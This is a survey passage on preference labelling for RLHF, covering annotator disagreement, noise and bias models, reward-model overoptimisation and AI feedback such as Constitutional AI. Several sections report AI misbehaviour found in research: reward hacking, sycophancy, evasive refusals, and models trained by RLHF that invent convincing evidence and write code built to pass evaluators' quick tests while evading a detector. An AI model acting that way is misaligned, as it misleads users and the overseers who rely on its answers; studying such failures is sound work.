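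For a small developer, labels can cost more than compute. The reinforcement learning run that Thinking Machines compared with distillation took 17,920 hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $36,000, which would buy at most 36,000 human labels at Lambert's prices.

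## Noise and disagreement in human labels

Paying several people to judge the same pair of answers helps most when their disagreements come from mistakes. But people also disagree when the two answers are almost equally good, or when they want different things from an answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give examples of pairs of answers that annotators disagreed about. In one pair, the prompt asks for an algorithm from number theory, and one answer gives the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and doesn't solve the problem. An annotator who doesn't know this might choose it. More labels can correct this mistake if most annotators notice that the answer is wrong.

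*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, includes a comparison that is close to a tie. A pet owner writes that only the drug Comfortis has worked on her dogs' fleas, and asks whether it is safe. One summary claims that fleas are becoming resistant to Comfortis, and the other claims that nothing has worked. Both misstate how well Comfortis works, so labels might split 52 to 48, and buying more labels would only confirm that the choice between the summaries hardly matters.

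In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. People who ask this question want different things. More labels would show more precisely how many people prefer long answers, but they would not remove the disagreement.

### Measured agreement

Agreement rates depend on who judges the answers and what options they have. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement in two groups of labellers, only one of which had taken a screening test. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers selected crowdworkers mainly by the quality of their writing and later compared the workers' choices with their own.

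For *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had three students judge a sample of 200 pairs without the option of a tie. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared labels from trained in-house annotators and from the general public on 209 pairs, and both groups could call the answers equal.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
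| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Students, on helpfulness | 70% |
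| Zhou and colleagues | Students, on harmlessness | 86% |
| Yan and colleagues | Trained group with public group | 70% |

Near-ties explain much of the disagreement that Yan and colleagues found. The two groups chose opposite winners on only 4.5 per cent of pairs. On most of the other pairs where they disagreed, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. When Yan and colleagues left out judgements of "same", the groups agreed on 77 per cent of pairs and chose opposite winners on 6.5 per cent. So when both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one about 92 per cent of the time.

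Zhou and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They had two language models judge each pair repeatedly and measured how clear the choice was by how consistent the verdicts were. The students' agreement was 66 per cent on the least clear pairs and 79 per cent on the clearest.

### If every disagreement were an error

The simplest model assumes that each pair has a right answer and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability e. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

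chance of agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 70 per cent implies that each annotator's error rate, e, is about 18 per cent. This is much lower than the 30 per cent rate of disagreement because when two annotators disagree, only one of them is wrong.

A majority of three annotators is right if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

(1 − e)³ + 3e(1 − e)² ≈ 0.91

A majority of five is right about 95 per cent of the time.

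Errors also make each label less informative. Suppose that people really prefer answers with a worked example in 60 per cent of pairs, which is a margin of 20 points over the other 40 per cent. Errors in both directions multiply this margin by 1 − 2e, or about 0.63, which leaves 12.6 points. The number of labels needed to distinguish a margin from chance grows with the inverse square of the margin. The usable signal per label therefore shrinks by

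(1 − 2e)² ≈ 0.4

and the developer needs about 2.5 times as many labels. If 100 perfect labels would have been enough to detect the preference, it now takes about 250.

Under this model, labelling more pairs is usually better than labelling the same pairs repeatedly. The majority vote of three labels has an error rate of 9 per cent, which makes it worth about 0.68 of a perfect label. Three labels on different pairs are worth 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 perfect labels. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where each verdict has to be right, or when suitable pairs are scarce.

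In OpenAI's summary comparisons, individual labellers agreed with researchers 72 per cent of the time. If labellers and researchers are equally accurate, this implies an error rate of about 17 per cent, and the model predicts that a majority of three labellers should agree with a researcher 78 per cent of the time. The measured figure was 77 per cent.

This doesn't prove that the disagreements were errors. The result would be the same if nobody made mistakes and, on every pair, 17 per cent of people sincerely preferred the less popular answer. Agreement of 70 per cent could also occur if everyone agreed on 40 per cent of pairs and people were evenly split on the rest. In that case, one label would be enough for each clear pair, but no number of labels would settle the others.

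### Testing whether disagreement reflects taste

Repeated judgements by the same person can help separate carelessness from taste. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people to their profiles and includes many prompts about values and cultural controversies. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of those people back two years later. Each participant talked to four models at once, then rated and ranked them.

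Participants gave their highest rating to the model they ranked first in only 68.8 per cent of cases. The rank correlation between ratings and rankings was 0.57, so the two put about 78 per cent of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. Participants therefore agreed with themselves about as often as InstructGPT's unscreened labellers agreed with each other. Comparing four conversations is harder than comparing two answers, so the figures aren't equivalent, but they suggest that a lot of disagreement comes from close choices and inconsistent judgement.

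People's general wishes were much more stable. Kirk and colleagues showed participants the descriptions of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92 per cent agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. But people with stable principles can be inconsistent about particular answers.

The best evidence for differences in taste comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. Annotators disagreed about the winner on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified likely causes, sometimes more than one per pair.

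| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command line and waits for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. In MultiPref, annotators also disagreed about safety, such as whether a model should answer a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

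Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. Their sample favours this conclusion because it leaves out pairs on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text instead of asking the annotators. Still, annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, so differences in taste are too common to treat as a minor exception.

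Some of the disagreement comes from the question labellers are asked. OpenAI asked them to weigh several qualities of a summary and to put its essence above its accuracy, but gave no fixed rule for trading one against the other. In one case, four labellers chose a summary that covered a bride's worries but misstated one of them, and three chose an accurate summary that missed the main point. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how often labellers face one.

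Asking narrower questions can increase agreement between annotators. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65 per cent of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety when they judged the two separately. If all disagreement were error, the usable signal per label would rise from 0.23 to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety, though each pair of responses would need two judgements.

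Labels also depend on whether annotators rate answers one at a time or compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for the same answers. The two methods gave different results for 58 per cent of 500 pairs, including cases where only one produced a tie. Annotators tended to reward detail when rating a single answer and accuracy when comparing two.

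### One reward model for a divided population

Suppose that 60 per cent of users prefer short answers to a certain kind of question and 40 per cent prefer long ones. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on all their labels will score short answers higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This gap accurately reflects the labels, but reinforcement learning maximizes the score, so it pushes the language model toward short answers even for the users who prefer long ones.

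With a penalty of weight β on distance from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a short answer by e^(score difference / β). If the starting model writes short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the new odds are about 58 to 1, so the policy gives short answers 98 per cent of the time, although 40 per cent of users want long ones. If the developer first replaces the labels on each pair with the majority choice, the reward model's training data no longer shows that users were divided.

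A small score difference could in principle identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing strongly contested pairs with pairs that annotators agreed on. A model trained on every individual label gave the contested pair the smaller difference 44 per cent of the time in MultiPref and 49 per cent in HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing.

Their alternative gives each answer a mean score and a variance, which is large when annotators are likely to disagree. It identified the contested pair 62 and 58 per cent of the time, and it predicted individual choices about as well as the standard model did. Another version, which predicts how likely annotators are to give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65 per cent on HelpSteer2. These gains are modest, and a developer who finds a contested pair still has to decide what the policy should do, such as ask the user what they want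 or follow one rule consistently.

### Selecting, checking and paying annotators

Screening annotators by their agreement with researchers assumes that the researchers are right. That assumption is reasonable for factual errors, but on matters of taste, screening selects people who share the researchers' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues' screening test partly measured agreement with researchers, yet the screened labellers agreed with each other less often than the unscreened ones. The two groups may have judged different material, so this doesn't show that screening was harmful.

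At an early stage, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80 per cent of Anthropic's data. More labels from the same 20 people would have reduced random error but provided little information about other people's preferences. The data was still useful despite low agreement, since the reward models trained on the helpfulness labels predicted quite accurately how often crowdworkers would choose each answer.

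*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a company can detect annotators who guess. In its model, an annotator either judges a pair carefully or guesses at random. An error rate of 18 per cent on clear pairs would mean guessing on about 37 per cent of them, since half of all guesses are right.

Comparing an annotator's labels with an expert's is a poor way to tell careful annotators from guessers on contested pairs. If a careful annotator and the expert each have a 60 per cent chance of preferring answer A, they will agree 52 per cent of the time, while a guesser will agree with the expert 50 per cent of the time. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator, and an annotator might produce only 1,000 labels in a week.

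One proposed check is to give annotators some of the same pairs twice. Someone who guesses will repeat their choice half the time, while a careful annotator might do so 95 per cent of the time, even on a pair that divides other people. The check works only if careless annotators choose at random, so it wouldn't catch someone who always picks the longer answer.

A company that can measure how carefully annotators work can tie their pay to it. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured consistency. They prove that the company's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks as 1/n under proportional pay, where n is the number of checked labels, but only as 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus. Quadrupling the checks would cut the loss to about a quarter with proportional pay and to a little under half with the bonus. The proof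 assumes that annotators weigh their pay against their effort. Paying for consistency also rewards annotators who label by a simple rule.

An annotator could also label consistently by asking a chatbot which response is better. A model that usually gives the same answer would help the annotator choose the same response when a comparison is repeated, and several annotators who used the same model would agree with each other unusually often. The agreement rate would rise even though the labels reflected human preferences less, and a majority vote would no longer remove the errors because they would not be independent. It is hard to tell how common this is, because a choice between A and B leaves no text to examine for signs of a language model.

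Developers sometimes give annotators AI assistance. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the students judged answers using lists of important features that language models had written for each prompt, and reading the same lists may have raised their agreement. If annotators let a model choose for them, the labels could lose much more information about individual preferences. When Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and conversations, it identified that person's favourite model 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 68.8 per cent for the participant's own ratings.

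### Training on contested labels

Label smoothing reduces the reward model's confidence in each label. The developer trains the model to give the chosen answer a probability of 1 − e rather than 1. With e = 18 per cent, the target is 0.82, and the loss is lowest when the chosen answer scores about 1.5 higher than the rejected one. Without smoothing, a larger score difference always reduces the loss on a pair with a single label, so the model can become too confident in wrong labels.

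Another method corrects the loss for the expected number of wrong labels. For the same error rate, it multiplies the loss for the chosen answer by 1.29 and subtracts 0.29 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss on perfect labels, but it varies more from one label to the next.

Both methods assume that the developer knows the error rate and that it is similar for every pair of answers. If 40 per cent of people actually prefer the answer that the majority rejects, treating their labels as errors makes the model too confident in the majority's choice.

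Discarding contested pairs is simpler but wastes labels. In the pure noise model with 70 per cent agreement, three annotators are unanimous on 55 per cent of pairs, and about 99 per cent of those unanimous labels are right. But each pair kept requires an average of 5.5 labels. In OpenAI's summary project, low-confidence labels were less useful than others, but leaving them out still made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out workers with poor agreement didn't help either.

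If labelers disagree because their tastes differ, discarding the pairs they disagree on removes evidence about the questions on which users differ. The reward model will still score answers to those questions, but only by extrapolating from pairs on which all the labelers agreed.

### Modelling groups separately

Training a separate reward model for each group can represent groups that want opposite things. If half of users prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, a shared model gives both kinds of answer the same score, while separate models can each learn one group's preference. The developer must know which group a user belongs to and collect enough labels from every group. With ten equal groups, each model gets only a tenth of the labels unless the models share what they learn.

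Kirk and colleagues tested a version that treats each person as a separate group. They trained Llama 3.1-8B on the PRISM ratings and fitted a short numerical profile for each participant, built from components that all participants shared. They trained a second model on the same ratings without profiles. Participants then compared these two models with the original model and with one that had only a written description of them in its prompt.

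| Model | Chosen as best first response |
|---|---|
| Trained with individual profiles | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Written description in the prompt | 17.7% |

Training on the ratings itself produced most of the improvement. After longer conversations, participants rated the model with profiles only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the model without them. Using the written descriptions worked less well than no personalisation, largely because it led to shorter answers.

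The small gain from profiles could mean that the participants' tastes overlapped more than their different backgrounds would suggest, or that there was too little information about each person. The original dataset has an average of about 46 ratings per participant, and a model would need more than that to reliably separate a person's tastes from noise when their ratings aren't always consistent.

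## Limits to adding more human labels

With unlimited money, a developer could buy enough labels for random errors to average out. But the labels would still go out of date as the policy changed, and reinforcement learning could still exploit the remaining faults in the reward model. Annotators also share some biases, and they can't judge every answer properly in the time they have.

### Labels that go out of date

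Suppose a policy's early answers to medical questions are either vague or specific, and annotators prefer the specific ones. Once the policy always gives specific answers, those labels do little to help the reward model tell correct answers from invented ones. The reward model has to extrapolate, and may do so badly.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected labels in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model with RLHF. Before each new round of training, it collected labels on the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, out of about 1.4 million. Meta was also recruiting annotators, who got quicker with practice, so this growth doesn't measure how quickly labels became outdated.

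Annotators had to read more to produce the later labels, and their preferences were less decisive. The average example grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens, partly because Meta chose to collect longer conversations. As the policy improved, annotators rated a much larger share of answer pairs as nearly equal. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice 80.7 per cent of the time when the annotator had rated one answer significantly better, but only 54.7 per cent when the annotator had rated the difference negligible or was unsure.

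Old labels still have some value. Meta kept public datasets of other models' answers in its training mix and saw no harm from them, but they could not replace labels on the current policy's outputs.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is a form of reward hacking in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

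They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. If every answer were 20 times as probable as before, the divergence would be ln(20), or about 3. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

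true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the results. The true reward peaks when log d = a/b − 1. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward is 1.0 at d = 1, peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5, and falls to zero when d is about 12.2. But the proxy's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d.

More labels raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple relation between the number of labels and the constants a and b. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but training four times on the same labels didn't. The gain from larger reward models was more predictable, because a stayed almost constant while b fell smoothly. In the example, cutting b from 0.4 to 0.35 would raise the peak by a quarter.

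A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise any sooner. A penalty on distance from the starting policy worked like stopping training early and did not improve the true reward at a given distance, although this result may depend on the training settings.

The formula also suggests why fresh labels are valuable. If the developer splits the same distance into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the true reward ends up b × d × log k higher than with a single round. In the example, one round to d = 8 leaves a true reward of 1.35, while four rounds of 2 would give about 5.8. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. The growing share of near-ties in Llama 2's data makes that assumption doubtful.

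Some methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that quality rises and then falls.

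In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model is right by definition, so the results can't show what happens when human labelers are mistaken.

### Biases that annotators share

Suppose that when two answers are equally good, annotators choose the one that agrees with the user 55 per cent of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the bias is hard to tell from chance. With 10,000 labels, it is 0.5 points, and a reward model can learn the bias reliably. It then scores the agreeing answer about 0.2 higher. If the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a weight of 0.1, training on this reward would raise the policy's rate of agreement from 50 to 88 per cent.

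This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth is called sycophancy. Lambert attributes it to human habits that labelling instructions often don't cover. He also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, since someone else may be less pleased to be agreed with. But a separate judge is impractical for long conversations, which have to continue while the annotator is working.

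Length bias is easier to measure. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as labels. Very early in training, a model picked the answer readers preferred 82 per cent of the time when that answer was longer, but only 57 per cent when it was shorter. Further training steadily raised the second figure without lowering the first.

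The model at first relied on length more than the voters did. Additional labels reduced this difference but could not remove the voters' own preference for longer answers. That preference may be partly justified, because a longer answer can be more complete.

Better labelling can reduce length and formatting bias in the preferences themselves. Wang and colleagues tested their models against several sets of preferences, with and without a statistical correction for length and formatting. The correction made a large difference on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, but little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines under strict quality control.

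The choice of training pairs also matters. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can recognise the better answer when the worse one has the more appealing style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 92.1 per cent in the easiest style condition and 54.0 per cent in the hardest. The team's own earlier 27-billion-parameter model scored 42.1 per cent in the hardest condition, so it usually chose the worse answer. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on their newly curated data scored 97.0 per cent in the easiest condition and 86.5 per cent in the hardest.

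### Answers that people can't judge in time

People also tend to approve of flawed answers that sound confident, especially when the answers are hard to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training makes this worse. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

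The researchers trained the question-answering model on rewards from two reward models, one trained on judgements of answers and arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated how their evaluators worked by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before | After |
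|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns compare the same questions, those the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become lazier.

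The trained models' errors had become harder to detect. In the reading task, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests. The original model's attempt passed 58.3 per cent, and its fault was much easier to find.

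Hiring more evaluators could make matters worse, because a majority vote makes the more common verdict even more common, including when it is wrong. If each evaluator independently approves a wrong answer with a probability of 65 per cent, a majority of three approves it 72 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 76 per cent. Voting reduces the error when that probability is below half. At 41 per cent, for example, a majority of three approves the wrong answer 37 per cent of the time.

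The reading experiment may overstate the problem for more capable models. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, while *Llama 2* gives a context limit of about 4,000 for its chat models. Wen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the whole passage may not have fit in its context. A policy that can't find the right answer can do little to earn more reward except argue better. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often.

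A type of detector that reads a model's internal activations had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' models.

Giving annotators better tools is more promising. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of checking preference pairs. Their starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, retraining on their labels raised the score to 71.4. With notes from a language model on what a good answer required, the score reached 72.1. When annotators could also use search engines and AI assistants, and had to look up facts and have code run, the score reached 74.2.

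The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators checked them, so the smallest gain may be noise, though the largest probably isn't. The benchmarks also don't show whether these tools would protect annotators from a policy that training has made more persuasive.

### Returns to more labels

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labels, which came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. They used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new prompt, and recorded the highest true reward it achieved with any number of candidates. This peak was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of labels.

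By this formula, doubling the labels from 300,000 to 600,000 would add only about a tenth of the gain that came from going from 600 to 300,000. Repeating that gain would take about 1.2 billion labels, which would cost over $1 billion even at Lambert's lowest price. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to log M fitted almost as well, and by that formula repeating the gain would take 150 million labels. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. The pattern was similar when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

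Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth as a selection problem. M comparisons can cover at most 2M different answers, and the best answer in a larger sample is only slightly better. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. In their proof, they assume that each answer's quality is independent of the others', whereas a real reward model can apply what it learns from one answer to others. They also didn't train a policy or use any human labels.

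Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate with each new batch of human labels when the total reached 1.4 million, and larger models did better with the same amount of data. This doesn't contradict the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because accuracy at predicting labels is different from true reward after optimisation.

In *WorldPM*, the benefit of more data depended on what the test measured. On deliberately flawed answers, such as those with factual errors or irrelevant content, the loss fell steadily for models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. On mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable answers, the largest model improved on all six tests and the smallest on none. On tests of human or GPT-4 preferences, the loss soon levelled off or rose at every size.

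Wang and colleagues suspect that the models were learning to give style less weight than did the people and GPT-4 whose preferences made up those tests. Once they corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on human preferences, but more training data still brought no improvement. Disagreement between annotators also limits how well any model can predict such labels, though that alone would not make the loss rise.

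The source of the labels mattered even when the number was the same. After training on 800,000 pairs from a single forum, a reward model scored 84.4 per cent on the RewardBench benchmark with StackExchange data, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. The forum data was most useful when other labels were scarce. On a test of judging code, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 60.8 per cent after training on 7,000 specially collected pairs, and 69.3 per cent if it had trained on StackExchange first. When a different set of 800,000 pairs replaced the 7,000, training on StackExchange first raised the score only from 72.2 to 73.5 per cent.

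*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares quantity with curation most directly. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. People checked some pairs, and language models judged others using examples that people had verified. In a test on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. With curation, scores kept rising as the data grew, and about 290,000 curated pairs produced a model that beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

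Some of the discarded pairs became useful when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Adding these swapped pairs to the 26 million pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels must therefore have been systematically wrong, and collecting more labels of the same kind would not have corrected the error.

Adding more labels therefore helped only when they were curated. In the project's first round, checking by people added 2.3 points to the reward model's score, while checking by language models without human examples added 0.1. However, language models had produced many of the original labels, so the failure of the uncurated data is stronger evidence about the quality of the existing public data than about the value of additional human labels.

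## AI feedback in place of human labels

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human annotator with a language model, which reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The rest of the RLHF pipeline, from the reward model onwards, can stay the same. AI labels are much cheaper than human labels, so developers can label new answers whenever the policy changes. This keeps the labels up to date but doesn't correct mistakes that the labelling model makes consistently.

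An AI label can also carry more detail than one person's choice. Developers ask the labeling model to answer with a single token, "A" or "B", and read the probability of each. If these are 0.56 and 0.24, with the rest on other tokens, dividing each by their sum gives 0.7 and 0.3. The reward model then learns to match these probabilities, known as a soft label, instead of treating A as the certain winner. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it matches them when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Several people would have to judge the pair to provide similar information.

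### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harmfulness. They first tested whether language models could pick the better answer in 438 comparisons written by the researchers. Larger models did better, and when they reasoned before choosing, they were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

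Their method relies on a short list of written principles, called the constitution, and has two stages. The first starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which therefore tends to comply with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer, and it advises against hacking.

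The researchers wrote 16 principles for this stage, each with its own wording for the critique and the revision. For each of 182,831 harmful prompts, the model revised its answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. They then trained a pre-trained model to imitate the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. This gives reinforcement learning a better start, because if the policy complied with every harmful request, the labeller would have no harmless answer to prefer. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, revisions written without them were almost equally harmless.

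In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, the labeller, receives the conversation, both answers and a principle drawn from a second list of 16. Under one of these principles, the labeller judges which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The labeller's probabilities for the two answers become a soft label.

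Soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the labeller reasoned before answering, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 100 per cent, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent. A 60 per cent label corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, compared with 4.6 for 99 per cent. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

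The reward model's training data combined the 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then followed the same procedure as in RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities. It was almost never evasive, whereas the policy trained on human labels often refused sensitive requests with a stock phrase.

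That comparison was uneven because the policy trained on human labels was tested against a different standard from the one it had learned. When the researchers collected those labels, they asked crowdworkers only about harm, which probably favoured refusals. For the final test, they told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections. The result is better evidence that AI labels let developers change their standards easily than that a language model is a better judge of harm.

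Models trained for too long gave overly harsh answers or added stock reassurances, such as telling a user who had asked about white supremacy that they were valued. The researchers then rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers.

People therefore still had a large part in the process. They wrote the principles, the examples in the labeller's prompt, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. They also supplied every helpfulness label and judged the final policies. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the principles ad hoc. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that such principles are specific enough to contain some of the designers' preferences.

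Later variants change where the principles come from. Collective Constitutional AI gathers them from members of the public, and Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model infer them from human labels. Either way, the AI labeller has to interpret words such as "ethical", and much of its judgement therefore comes from its training.

### Human and AI labels compared directly

Lee and colleagues made a fairer comparison on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, then used each to train a policy. The reward models and policies were all versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. Human evaluators then ranked answers from the two policies and from their shared starting model, which had received only supervised training.

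| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels in the table was statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately. They judged answers harmless 88 per cent of the time for the model trained with AI labels, 76 per cent for the model trained with human labels and 64 per cent for the starting model.

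Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have impressed the evaluators. Lee and colleagues estimated how the ratio of two summaries' lengths affected which one evaluators chose, then predicted how often each policy would beat the starting model if their summaries were equally long. The predicted win rates were 59 per cent with AI labels and 61 per cent with human labels. Length may therefore explain more than half of each policy's lead over the starting model, but the two kinds of label still did about equally well.

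The reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted human choices on 74.2 per cent of new summary pairs, compared with 79.3 per cent for the one trained on human labels, yet the policies trained with the two models were equally good. In another test, a simpler labelling prompt produced a more accurate reward model but a worse policy. A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful it will be in training.

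Lee and colleagues also tried a labeller no larger than the policy, PaLM 2 XS. It agreed with people on only 62.7 per cent of summary pairs, compared with 78.0 per cent for PaLM 2 Large. Evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68 per cent of the time. After correcting for length, the figure was 59 per cent, the same as with the larger labeller. A reward model trained on many pairs can average out some of a weak labeller's errors, which may explain why the weaker labeller harmed the policy so little.

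Combining human and AI labels did not clearly help. A summarisation policy trained on both beat the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for one trained on human labels alone, and evaluators liked the two policies equally. This was one experiment on a task that already had 92,000 human comparisons. AI labels might help more where human labels are scarce.

### A stronger labeller or better labels

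Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned whether AI preference labels are a good use of a strong model. In many open training recipes, a model first imitates answers from GPT-3.5 and then learns from preference labels by GPT-4. Any improvement in the second step could come from learning from preferences or from GPT-4 being a stronger teacher than GPT-3.5.

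To find out which, the researchers gave several base models the same set of prompts and varied the training:

1. imitation of GPT-3.5 answers on all the prompts;
2. imitation of GPT-3.5 answers on 10 per cent of the prompts, then GPT-4's preference labels on the rest;
3. imitation of GPT-4 answers on all the prompts;
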